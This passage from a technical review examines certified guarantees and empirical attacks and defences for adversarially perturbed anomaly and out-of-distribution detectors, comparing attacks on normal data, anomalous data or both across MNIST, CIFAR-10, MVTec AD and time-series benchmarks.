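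At a fixed threshold, even the guarantees can differ between normal and anomalous inputs. A normal input is safe from a false alarm if its score is at least ε below the threshold, and an anomaly is safe from a miss if its score is more than ε above it. With a threshold of 20 and a budget of 3, an attacker might raise the good nut's score from 19 to 22 and cause a false alarm, but could not lower the scratched nut's score from 24 to below 21. An operator concerned about one kind of error therefore needs the scores near the threshold as well as the certified AUROC.

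### How much protection the figures represent

The guarantee varies widely between the digits behind the MNIST averages. At a radius of 72/255, the two-sided guarantee is 96.2 when the normal class is 0 or 1, but only 14.1 for the digit 2 and 15.6 for the digit 5. A value below 50 means that the proof cannot rule out an attack that reverses the ranking, not that such an attack exists. The digit 6 has a higher clean AUROC than the digit 7 (98.7 against 97.1) but a lower guarantee at 72/255 (74.9 against 81.2). This can happen because the certificate depends on how wide each gap is, while the ordinary AUROC counts only whether it is positive.

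On CIFAR-10, the method's mean AUROC is only 57.4 before any attack, below the 64.8 of both the one-class SVM and Deep SVDD. Its two-sided guarantee is below 50 at 16/255 and falls to 22.5 at 72/255. In a further test with cats as the normal class and dogs as anomalies, the clean AUROC barely exceeded 55. Béthune and colleagues attribute the low scores to the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much two photographs differ in content.

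The radii are also small. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. The largest radius reported for MNIST is 72/255, or 0.28, which allows about 2.6 steps per pixel when spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the same images would allow an ℓ2 change of up to 224/255, about three times that radius.

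### Which anomalies are cheap to hide

Béthune and colleagues also conclude from the 1-Lipschitz property that a small perturbation can hide only anomalies that are already close to normal. An anomaly passes once its score drops to the threshold τ, and the score falls by at most the size of the perturbation, so the perturbation must have size at least s(z) − τ. This lower bound is ten times as large for a scratched nut that scores 10 above the threshold as for one that scores 1 above it.

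"Close" here means close in pixel values, which has little to do with how serious a fault is. A hairline crack that changes a few dozen pixels may be dangerous even though a small perturbation could hide it, while a harmless change in an image's lighting can change its pixel values a lot.

The argument also requires the score to grow with distance from the normal data, which the 1-Lipschitz property doesn't ensure. A detector that gives every input the same score is 1-Lipschitz but catches no anomalies. The distant inputs that Bouman and Heskes's autoencoders reconstructed well already score below the threshold, so an attacker need not alter them.

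*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) addresses this weakness with a detector that learns boxes around the normal data and reconstructs each input from a code based on the boxes. An input outside every box has a nearly empty code. The decoder has a certified Lipschitz constant near 1, so it maps any such code close to one fixed output, and the reconstruction error stays above a known minimum. This bound held for every test point outside all the boxes. The certified decoder lowered the mean AUROC from 0.908 to 0.851, so the unconstrained version remains the default.

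Other recent work offers weaker forms of the Lipschitz argument. In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, a network f learns to output −x for each normal row x of a table, and the score is ‖f(x) + x‖₂. If f is L-Lipschitz, a perturbation of size ε moves f(x) by at most Lε and x by ε, so the score changes by at most (L + 1)ε. This bound applies equally to both attacks, but it gives a usable number only if L has a known bound for the trained network. *ARTA* (2026), which works on sensor readings over time, also assumes that a Lipschitz constant exists and explicitly offers no global robustness guarantee.

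### Certificates for the attack on anomalous data only

Some certificates cover only one direction of attack by design. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses multi-class classifiers that treat low confidence as a sign that an input belongs to none of the known classes. Its guarantee limits how confident the classifier can become when an attacker alters an input from outside those classes, but does not cover attacks that make a member of a known class look like an outsider.

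The limit comes from interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker can give it and carries these ranges through the network. For example, if one unit can take values from 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 1, then twice the first minus three times the second lies between −1 and 4. The ranges at the last layer give an upper bound on the confidence, and training lowers this bound on a large set of outside images. The true worst-case AUROC must lie between the guaranteed value and the value after the best attack found.

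With house-number photographs as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outside data, the guaranteed AUROC was 98.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, and the AUROC under attack was 98.4%. The problem was harder with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the similar CIFAR-100 as the outside data. At a budget of 0.01, one version of the method had a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% and an AUROC of 48.2% under attack. The AUROC of a standard detector trained on outside images without certification fell from 92.4% on unaltered images to 11.0% under attack.

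These guarantees are one-sided, so the fair comparison is with the one-sided figures for the signed distance method. Even that comparison is rough, because Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their classifiers with class labels and real outside images. Their budget was also larger than it looks, since an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 141/255.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) gives two reasons for certifying only the out-of-distribution data. First, an imperceptible change should never cause a foreign object to be accepted as a member of a known class, but some small changes to a genuine member may make it unusual enough to reject. Second, robustness for the known classes tends to reduce accuracy. A factory might disagree with the first reason, since altering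 the photograph of a good nut doesn't make the nut defective.

Their system keeps an ordinary classifier and adds a small certified network that estimates the probability q(x) that an input belongs to any known class. With K classes, the combined confidence anywhere within the budget is at most

1/K + (K − 1)/K · max q(x′),

where x′ ranges over the altered inputs. If the small network stays near zero, the confidence stays near 1/K even when an attacker has completely fooled the main classifier. With nine types of animal as the known classes and flowers as the outside data, the guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% and the attacked one 58.0%, compared with 96.9% on clean images.

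Meinke and colleagues also found that, at a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine inputs, no method they tested, including their own, could guarantee a useful limit on the share of altered outside images that pass. A method can therefore guarantee an AUROC above chance without guaranteeing anything meaningful at the threshold an operator would choose.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomized smoothing can certify an existing detector without limiting its slope. The detector classifies many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise, and the majority label is the output. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies receives the majority label, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and 80% agreement, the radius is 0.21. The same formula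 applies whether the majority label is "normal" or "anomalous", but the radius must be computed separately for each input.

*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies this to factory images and combines the results over all thresholds into a certified AUROC. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.2 and with σ = 0.25, the certified AUROC was 98.2% for grids, 91.7% for toothbrushes, 66.7% for wood and 12.4% for bottles. Much of the drop for bottles came from the noise itself, which can hide the fault when it is heavy. Raising σ from 0.125 to 0.25 cut their AUROC from 99.9% to 66.5% before any attack. Spread evenly over a 256 × 256 colour image, a radius of 0.2 changes each value by only about a ninth of a brightness step.

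The theorem in that paper gives the guarantee for the average score of the noisy copies, but the smoothing argument supports it only for the majority decision, because a few extreme scores can pull the average across the threshold while most copies stay on the other side.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends smoothing to multi-class systems and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. It covers both data from the known classes and data from outside them.

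*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with averages by using the median score of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 can move the median no lower than the 31st percentile of the original noisy scores and no higher than the 69th. These percentiles can be at different distances from the median, so this bound, unlike the Lipschitz one, can allow a larger change in one direction than in the other.

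The certificate measures the attack by dynamic time warping, a distance computed after aligning two series by stretching or shifting them slightly in time. Under this measure, a heartbeat recorded a moment late counts as almost unchanged. The method converts each ℓ2 radius into a smaller warping radius, which drops to zero for signals that vary too much within the permitted time shift. On satellite telemetry, only 51% to 54% of inputs received a non-zero radius, depending on the detector. On water-quality data, a time-series version of Deep SVDD had 99.5% of inputs certified, with a mean radius of 0.189.

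More noise extends the guarantee but worsens detection. On a dataset of server measurements, raising the noise level σ from 0.5 to 2.0 increased one detector's mean radius from 0.083 to 0.456 but cut its F1-score from 0.624 to 0.315. The F1-score combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are genuine.

A non-zero radius also does not show that the decision was right. On credit-card data, smoothing reduced the same detector's AUROC from 0.900 to 0.300, yet 99.86% of inputs were certified. Liu and colleagues therefore also report certified accuracy and F1-scores, which count only correct decisions that no permitted attack can change. They calculate these scores separately for attacks that cause misses and attacks that cause false alarms.

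## Attack experiments: perturbing normal data, anomalous data or both

The guaranteed bounds don't show which of the two attacks does more damage in practice. Lo, Oza and Patel measured this in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*. They attacked the same undefended autoencoder by altering only the normal test images, only the anomalous ones, or both.

### One autoencoder under three attacks

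The comparison covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of fashion product. These datasets were made to test ordinary classifiers, so Lo and colleagues turned each one into ten one-class problems. In one MNIST problem, the autoencoder trains only on zeros. Its test set is half new zeros and half anomalies, drawn in equal numbers from the digits 1 to 9. The AUROC figures are means over the ten problems.

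The attack is the signed PGD scheme, with an ℓ∞ budget that differs between datasets. The number of PGD steps in the main runs is uncertain, but it must have been more than one, because PGD reduced the AUROC on MNIST to 0.051, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole budget in a single step, reduced it only to 0.350. The exact number of steps probably matters little, since extra steps barely strengthened the attack. A larger budget strengthened it a great deal.

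| Dataset | Budget | No attack | Normal data attacked | Anomalous data attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.167 | 0.939 | 0.051 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.284 | 0.788 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.111 | 0.332 | 0.034 |

On MNIST, the attack on normal data made an excellent detector rank most pairs of normal and anomalous samples in the wrong order. With the same budget, the attack on anomalous data lowered its performance by only 0.025. The difference between the attacks was smaller on Fashion-MNIST and smallest on CIFAR-10, but the budget also decreased from each dataset to the next. The CIFAR-10 detector was barely better than chance before any attack, so its results are weak evidence about how the attacks affect detectors that work.

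Lowering an anomaly's score reduces AUROC only when the score drops below that of some normal image. If the two groups start far apart, an attack can lower the anomalies' scores a long way with little effect on the ranking, so the small loss of 0.025 could have come with a large fall in those scores. Once the attack on normal data had closed the gap, adding the attack on anomalous data lowered the MNIST AUROC by a further 0.116, from 0.167 to 0.051.

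The AUROC also varied widely between classes, which the averages do not show. Under the two-sided attack on MNIST, it was 0.463 with the digit 1 as the normal class and at most 0.026 with any other digit. Near-perfect performance on unaltered images gave no protection, as the AUROC for the digit 0 fell from 0.994 to 0.000.

The two-sided attack was just as damaging on two datasets made for anomaly detection. On MVTec AD, a budget of 2/255 reduced the AUROC from 0.667 to 0.032. On the surveillance video dataset ShanghaiTech, a budget of 8/255 reduced it from 0.523 to 0.034. On MNIST, the attack reduced the AUROC of six other autoencoder-based detectors to between 0.056 and 0.295. Lo and colleagues report no one-sided attacks for these cases, so their evidence that normal data are easier to attack comes from one small autoencoder and three datasets.

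Earlier evaluations altered either normal or anomalous data, but not both. *ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) altered only normal images. In one test, with the digit 8 as the normal class, the AUROC of LSA, an existing autoencoder method, fell from 0.953 to 0.56 at a budget of 0.05 and to 0.17 at 0.1, or about 26 brightness steps. The evaluation of a defence called APAE altered only anomalous inputs. The choice matters because the undefended MNIST autoencoder scores 0.167 under an attack on normal images and 0.939 under an attack on anomalous ones.

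### Why raising the reconstruction error is easier than lowering it

An invented example shows how this difference can arise. The images have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 25/255, or about 0.098. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the rebuilt image stays the same while the attacker alters the input.

The autoencoder rebuilds a normal image with an error of 0.05 in every pixel, so the score is 1,024 × 0.05² = 2.6. The attacker moves each pixel another 0.098 away from its rebuilt value, which raises the score to 1,024 × 0.148² = 22.4.

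An anomalous image has a stray stroke. The error is 0.5 in the 60 pixels of the stroke and 0.05 in the other 964, which gives a score of 17.4. The attacker can remove the small errors completely but can only reduce each large one from 0.5 to 0.402. The score falls to 60 × 0.402² = 9.7.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 2.6 | 22.4 |
| Anomalous image | 17.4 | 9.7 |

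Altering only the normal image raises its score from 2.6 to 22.4, above the anomaly's 17.4, which reverses the ranking. Altering only the anomalous image lowers its score from 17.4 to 9.7, which is still above the normal image's 2.6. The MNIST results show the same pattern. The attack on normal data can increase the error in any pixel, while the attack on anomalous data can only reduce error that already exists, and the budget limits the reduction in each pixel.

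This explanation depends on the ℓ∞ norm. The attack on the normal image changes 1,024 pixels by 0.098 each, for an ℓ2 distance of 3.14. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3.14 could concentrate the change on the stroke and lower the anomalous image's score to 1.1, below the unaltered normal image's 2.6. Attacking either image alone would then reverse the ranking. The results of Lo and colleagues therefore cannot establish that normal data are easier to attack under every kind of budget.

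Altering the input to a real autoencoder also changes the image it rebuilds, so an attacker can manipulate both. Lo and colleagues tested an attack that alters only the outermost ring of pixels, each by up to 160 brightness levels on MNIST. Attacking both normal and anomalous images this way reduced the AUROC to 0.014. In sample images from a stronger version of the attack, the rebuilt anomalous digits kept their shape, while the rebuilt normal digits became unrecognisable.

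### The attacker's choice of loss

An attack increases or decreases a loss, and small differences in how that loss is defined can change the result. Lo and colleagues compared three losses on the undefended autoencoder, each with a positive sign for normal images and a negative sign for anomalous ones. Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, E is the encoder and D is the decoder.

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
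|---|---|---|---|
| Error against the altered image, ‖D(E(x′)) − x′‖ | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| Error against the original image, ‖D(E(x′)) − x‖ | 0.106 | 0.180 | 0.070 |
| Change in the code, ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ | 0.773 | 0.715 | 0.433 |

The best loss for an attack is the detector's own score. The detector receives only x′ at test time, so it compares the rebuilt image with x′. An attack that measures the error against x therefore optimises a slightly different quantity. This makes the attack only slightly weaker against the undefended autoencoder, but against an adversarially trained one, the MNIST AUROC was 0.863 when the error was measured against x and 0.357 when it was measured against x′. An evaluation that used only the error against x would have greatly overestimated that defence.

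The attack on the code also has the flaw that it can affect only normal images. For an anomalous image, the negative sign in the formula means that the attacker minimizes ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, which is already zero before the attack begins, so the image is left unchanged. The attack's 0.773 on MNIST is therefore best compared with the 0.167 that PGD achieved on normal images alone, and by that comparison it is still far weaker than PGD.

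Salehi and colleagues nevertheless call the attack on the code the stronger of the two. They wanted a good training signal, and their evidence is that training against this attack gave a mean AUROC of 0.975 on unaltered MNIST images, compared with 0.964 for training against attacks on the reconstruction error. These figures measure how well the trained model detects ordinary anomalies, not how much damage the attack does. Salehi and colleagues also point out that a decoder can suppress a disturbance in the code, which would explain why a large change in the code need not raise the reconstruction error much.

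### Detectors with several normal classes

Experiments on out-of-distribution detectors, which accept several normal classes, show that normal data are not always easier to attack than anomalous data. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked many such detectors using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and averaged the results over eight out-of-distribution datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of birds and flowers.

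Five of the undefended detectors appear below, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The first three all use a vision transformer but differ in how they turn its output into a score.

| Detector | No attack | Normal data attacked | Anomalous data attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, confidence in the likeliest class | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, distance to the nearest class | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
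| Transformer, relative distance | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| OpenGAN, using image features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| OpenGAN, using pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The attack on anomalous data did more damage with the confidence score, while the attack on normal data did more damage with the distance score. The same was true with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as normal data. With the confidence score, the figures were 0.269 for attacked normal data and 0.129 for attacked anomalous data. With the distance score, they were 0.053 and 0.279, respectively.

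The shape of the accepted region may explain this. The distance score measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, so the accepted region encloses each class, and a normal image can be pushed out of it in many directions. The confidence score uses no such centre, so it accepts an anomalous image if one class dominates the others, however far the image lies from the training data. The relative distance subtracts the distance to the data as a whole, which partly cancels the effect of moving a normal image away from all the classes. The two attacks did almost equal damage to that score. The experiment did not test this explanation, and having ten or more accepted classes probably helps the attack on anomalous data regardless.

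Every detector did worse when both normal and anomalous data were attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues remark that attacking both effectively doubles the perturbation budget. This matches the certified bounds, where a two-sided attack with budget ε can close a gap of 2ε.

They also found that attacking the classifier is a poor way to test the detector. Earlier tests of a defence called OSAD used only attacks meant to make its classifier choose the wrong class. Under such an attack, its AUROC for detecting outside images was 0.813, but this fell to 0.544 when the attack targeted the detection score directly. Classification accuracy was lower under the attack on the classifier (41.9%) than under the attack on the detector (77.7%).

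### Attacking a nearest-neighbour detector

Attacking the detector's own score is harder if the score has no useful gradient. Memory-bank detectors such as PatchCore have this problem because a small change to the image can change which bank entry is nearest to a patch, and the gradient then changes abruptly. An attacker who moves a patch away from one entry may also bring it closer to another.

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk attack a detector that uses DINOv2, a large image network pretrained to recognize general visual features. The detector converts each image into 1,024 patches and compares them with the patches of one to eight normal reference images. The image's score is the mean of the largest 1% of the patch distances, or about ten patches.

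The attack replaces the nearest-neighbour search with a small neural network, the DistanceProbe, which works as follows:

1. The attacker collects 50 normal images of the product that are not among the detector's reference images.
2. DINOv2 converts them into patches, and the attacker computes the true distance d from each patch to the memory bank.
3. The probe learns to predict log(1 + d) from the patch's features. The logarithm keeps a few very large distances from dominating the training.
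4. PGD follows the gradient of the probe's predictions back through DINOv2 to the pixels, for 20 steps.
5. The real detector, with its nearest-neighbour search, scores the altered image.

On held-out images, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the true distances for every product. Khan and Krawczyk then attacked both normal and anomalous images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using MVTec AD and two similar sets of factory images, VisA and MPDD. The results below are for four reference images. PRO, or per-region overlap, measures how well the detector's anomaly map covers each faulty region.

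| Benchmark | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | PRO, no attack | PRO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.975 | 0.258 | 0.924 | 0.113 |
| VisA | 0.912 | 0.249 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| MPDD | 0.787 | 0.321 | 0.905 | 0.059 |

Using more reference images did not reliably protect the undefended detector. A noisy gradient had made it harder to attack but not robust, and with eight reference images its AUROC under attack on MVTec AD was 0.235.

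The AUROC figures may still understate the danger, because the attack does not directly optimise the image's score. It raises the mean predicted distance of the truly normal patches and lowers that of the truly faulty ones. On a scratched nut, this hides the scratch but makes the clean metal look anomalous. That is effective against the anomaly map, but the image's score depends on the ten or so patches with the highest predicted distances, wherever they lie. Raising the distances of clean patches therefore makes the nut less likely to be accepted.

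A learned stand-in also gives only approximate gradients. Lo and colleagues measured how much this weakens an attack by comparing a stand-in's gradients with the exact ones on their own defended autoencoder. On MNIST, attacks with the exact gradients reduced the AUROC to 0.706, while attacks with the stand-in's gradients reduced it only to 0.816.

Khan and Krawczyk report no results for perturbing only normal or only anomalous data, so their experiment cannot show which attack a memory-bank detector is more vulnerable to. Their probe would not be ideal for testing this because it was trained only on patches from normal images. Its gradients are most reliable near normal patches and may be poor on an anomaly such as a scratch. If the attack on anomalous data were weaker, the cause could be the probe rather than the detector.

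### Probing a detector without gradients

Some attackers can only submit inputs and see whether the system accepts them. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, simulated such an attacker against a one-class SVM and a two-class linear classifier. The attacker first submits exploratory inputs, then uses the accepted ones as anchors for generating a larger batch of attacks.

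The researchers measured the share of attacks that the system accepted. They also measured "data leakage", the share of attacks that fell within a one-class SVM's boundary around the legitimate training data. High data leakage means that the attacks closely resemble normal inputs. The researchers used two artificial datasets and a set of mouse movements recorded from humans and bots.

| Data | Accepted by one-class detector | Accepted by two-class classifier | Leakage, one-class detector | Leakage, two-class classifier |
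|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | 56% | 89% | 67% | 0% |
| Artificial, 10 features | 4% | 99% | 67% | 10% |
| Mouse movements | 88% | 99% | 23% | 1% |

The one-class detector was harder to evade in every case, but the attacks on it were closer to the legitimate data. Because its accepted region is small, any input it accepts is likely to resemble a normal one. Sethi and colleagues argue that this resemblance makes recovery from an attack difficult. Attacks that lie apart from the normal data form a pattern that the defender can detect and train against, but if they overlap with the normal data, the defender may have to find new features.

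They illustrate the trade-off with N yes-or-no features, where the only known legitimate example has "yes" for all of them. A classifier that checks one feature accepts half of all random inputs. A one-class detector that checks every feature accepts only 1 in 2^N, or 1 in 1,024 for ten features. However, any attacker who gets past this detector has found the legitimate example itself.

Protection varied widely across the experiments. The one-class detector accepted 88% of attacks on the mouse-movement data, even though those data have 26 features. The leakage measure used the same kind of one-class SVM, with the same settings, as the detector under attack, so some of the overlap came from the test's design.

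Unlike the PGD attackers, this attacker succeeds with any accepted input. It does not have to start from a particular anomaly or stay within a perturbation budget. A bot can copy human mouse movements and remain a bot, so being close to normal data does not hinder it. A supplier who wants to sell a scratched nut, however, has to disguise that nut. Using a photograph of a different, undamaged nut would be a substitution, not a small perturbation.

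### What an evaluation should report

AUROC does not measure how many errors an operator would see at a given threshold. Suppose the operator in the pixel example had set the threshold at 12. The attack on the anomalous image lowers its score from 17.4 to 9.7 and causes a miss, but the AUROC stays perfect because 9.7 is still above the normal image's 2.6. Likewise, the AUROC of 0.939 for attacked anomalies on MNIST is consistent with few misses or many, depending on the threshold.

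An evaluation should therefore set the threshold on unaltered data before the attack, for example at a false alarm rate of 1% on held-out normal inputs. It should then report the false alarm rate on attacked normal inputs and the miss rate on attacked anomalous inputs. Lo and colleagues report one error rate, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but only for defended detectors under the two-sided attack. Researchers usually compute this rate from the attacked scores, so the threshold changes with the attack. An operator who had set the threshold in advance could see quite different error rates.

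The attack also needs checking, because a weak attack makes any detector look robust. Lo and colleagues used four checks on their own defence: repeated steps should do more damage than a single step, white-box attacks more than black-box ones, and a larger budget more than a smaller one, while an attack with an unlimited budget should succeed completely. Failing a check suggests that the attack is flawed, though passing all four does not prove that it is the strongest available.

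Researchers disagree about whether to perturb normal and anomalous data at the same time. Lo and colleagues favour perturbing both because it is the strongest attack, and a defence can look good under weaker ones. Their adversarially trained MNIST autoencoder had an AUROC of about 0.75 when either normal or anomalous data was perturbed alone, but only 0.357 when both were. Measuring how badly an attack can disrupt the ranking of normal and anomalous data therefore requires perturbing both.

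The objection to perturbing both normal and anomalous data is that few attackers control every input. A supplier can polish or paint its own nuts but cannot touch those of its competitors. A fraudster controls fraudulent payments but has no access to most honest customers' payments. Some attackers control only part of a single input. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) considers an attacker who changes sensor readings under a strict budget and can influence one sensor's result through the readings of others. At the factory, a two-sided attacker would have to take over the camera or its connection to the detector and know which nuts were really scratched.

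Much of this disagreement disappears once the threshold is fixed. The detector then classifies each input separately, so altering the scratched nuts does not change how many good nuts it rejects. A two-sided attack therefore produces the same false alarm rate as an attack on normal data alone and the same miss rate as an attack on anomalous data alone. In the opening example with seven nuts, the two-sided attack caused two false alarms and two misses, which are the errors of the two one-sided attacks combined. The extra damage appears only in the AUROC, which compares attacked normal inputs with attacked anomalous ones. Reporting both error rates is therefore useful to the operator whichever inputs an attacker controls.

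This reasoning fails if one input can affect the result for another. That can happen with OpenGAN, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran, following its developers' instructions, in a mode where information leaks between the images in a batch. A review queue has the same effect even if the detector scores every input separately. Suppose a bank's investigators can check only the 100 highest-scoring payments each day. A fraudster could lower the score of a fraudulent payment and also make many harmless payments that look suspicious, pushing the fraudulent one out of the queue. The fraudster would then have both the means and the motive to perturb normal and anomalous data, and whether the fraud was caught would depend on the ranking.

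## Defence experiments: training without real anomalies

Adversarial training is the most common defence for image classifiers. The defender attacks the current version of the model, adjusts the model so that it gives the right answer on the altered inputs, and repeats this throughout training. In symbols, the defender looks for

min over θ of the average of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, label; θ) ),

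where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which is large when the model gets the label wrong. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

To train a detector against an attack, the defender needs examples of whatever the attacker will alter. A factory can train its detector on altered photographs of good nuts, but without photographs of scratched nuts it cannot train against the attack that makes a scratched nut look good.

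### Training on attacked normal data

In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo and colleagues measured the effect of this gap. They adversarially trained the small autoencoder from their attack experiments on normal images alone, then repeated the same three attacks. The table gives the mean AUROC on MNIST. The last row adds their own defence, PrincipaLS.

| Defence | No attack | Normal data attacked | Anomalous data attacked | Both attacked |
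|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.167 | 0.939 | 0.051 |
| Adversarial training | 0.961 | 0.745 | 0.753 | 0.357 |
| Adversarial training with PrincipaLS | 0.973 | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.706 |

Adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.167 to 0.745 when the attacker altered normal images. When the attacker altered anomalous images, the training lowered the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.753, so the defence made this attack more effective. Under this attack, the AUROC also fell on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.788 to 0.677, but barely changed on CIFAR-10.

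Lo and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting on attacked normal images. This could happen if the autoencoder learns during training to rebuild the attacker's noise along with the normal image. It may then also rebuild an altered anomaly more faithfully, which lowers the anomaly's score.

The defence raised the MNIST autoencoder's AUROC under the two-sided attack from 0.051 to 0.357. But it lowered the AUROC under an attack on anomalous data only, which is the attack a supplier would use to sell scratched nuts. This harm does not show in the two-sided result. On the factory images of MVTec AD, the defence barely raised even the two-sided AUROC, from 0.032 to 0.053 at a budget of 2/255.

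Salehi and colleagues had earlier trained an autoencoder, ARAE, against attacks on its code. For each normal image x and its attacked version x′, the training minimises

‖x − D(E(x′))‖² + 0.1 · ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖².

The first term trains the decoder to rebuild the original image from the altered one, and the second keeps the two images' codes close. ARAE mainly aimed to detect ordinary anomalies better by learning features specific to the normal class. Its robustness test covered only attacks on normal images of the digit 8, where its AUROC was 0.86 at a budget of 0.05 and 0.76 at 0.1. When Lo and colleagues attacked both normal and anomalous images at a budget of 25/255 (0.098), their version of ARAE had an average AUROC of 0.133 over the ten digits.

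APAE, another early defence, tries to undo the attack when an input arrives. Its developers argued that adversarial training does not apply to novelty detection, and tested it only on attacked anomalies. Under the two-sided attack on MNIST, APAE scored 0.104, little better than no defence.

### Compressing the autoencoder's code

PrincipaLS, short for "principal latent space", exploits the fact that a one-class detector needs to remember only one class. It inserts a severe compression step between the encoder and the decoder:

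1. The encoder turns a 32 × 32 image into a 4 × 4 grid of feature vectors.
2. A first PCA replaces each vector with a single number, its position along one fixed direction. This leaves 16 numbers.
3. A second PCA describes these 16 numbers as a mixture of eight fixed patterns. This leaves eight numbers.
4. The two inverse steps expand the eight numbers to a full-sized code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it.

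The direction and the patterns come from normal images. Training updates them as running averages and then freezes them, so an attacker at test time can influence only the eight numbers. The decoder therefore tends to produce an image of the normal class, whatever the input. When the digit 2 was the normal class, the decoder reconstructed an attacked anomaly as a 2, so the reconstruction error was large.

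Combining the compression with adversarial training raised the two-sided AUROC on MNIST from 0.357 to 0.706. The first PCA alone reached 0.566. However, the AUROC under attacks on anomalous data was 0.881, still below the 0.939 reached without a defence, so the defence only partly reduced the harm from adversarial training. PrincipaLS also did poorly on MVTec AD, where the two-sided AUROC was 0.243.

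The same compression makes an ordinary image classifier much less accurate. With adversarial training, a ten-class CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 83.3% of unaltered images and 51.2% of attacked ones. Adding PrincipaLS cut these figures to 36.0% and 30.6%, because one direction cannot hold the information that separates ten classes. Allowing 64 directions raised them to 72.7% and 48.3%. But the MNIST detector's two-sided AUROC fell from 0.706 to 0.557 with 64 directions, because the extra directions preserve details that a one-class detector does not need and an attacker can use.

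Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically against the defence. One looks for inputs whose codes the compression barely changes, and the other pushes the compressed code away from its original position. Each attack combines its new goal with the usual goal of changing the reconstruction error. Giving the new goal more weight made both attacks less damaging. This is modest evidence of robustness, because PGD can already compute gradients through the compression, so the experiment rules out only two ways of improving on PGD.

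### Supplying artificial anomalies

A defender can also use artificial anomalies in place of real ones. These may be photographs from other sources, images from a generator or distorted copies of normal images. The defender labels them anomalous and trains the model to separate them from the normal data. During training, the attack can then raise the scores of normal images and lower those of artificial anomalies.

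Azizmalayeri and colleagues took this approach with ATD, an out-of-distribution detector for data with several normal classes. ATD extracts features with a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training on the normal classes. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell normal features from anomalous ones. The anomalous features come from photographs of food and from a generator trained to fool the discriminator. Training applies attacks to the normal images and the food photographs but not to the generated features, since the generator already makes those as hard to detect as it can.

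With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and an attack budget of 8/255, ATD had an AUROC of 0.943 without an attack, 0.837 with normal data attacked, 0.862 with anomalous data attacked and 0.693 with both attacked. Much of this protection came from the feature extractor. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinarily trained network, the AUROC with both attacked fell to 0.029. It fell to 0.511 when they kept the extractor but trained the discriminator without attacks. The extractor was trained on labelled examples of ten classes, which a one-class defender does not have.

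They also tested ATOM, a defence designed to resist only attacks on outside images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ATOM had an AUROC of 0.728 when the attacker altered outside images and 0.089 when the attacker altered normal ones. The autoencoder trained only on attacked normal images had the reverse problem, so each defence protected mainly the kind of input it was designed for.

Training against both attacks has its own drawback, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrate with points in a plane. They trained a small network to separate normal points from anomalous ones and varied which points they attacked during training, with an attack budget of 1. Attacking the normal points pushed the boundary outwards, leaving a safety margin around them that was narrower on the side facing the anomalies. Attacking the anomalies pulled the boundary towards the normal points on that side. When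 they attacked both groups, the margin around the normal points grew only in directions where there were no anomalies.

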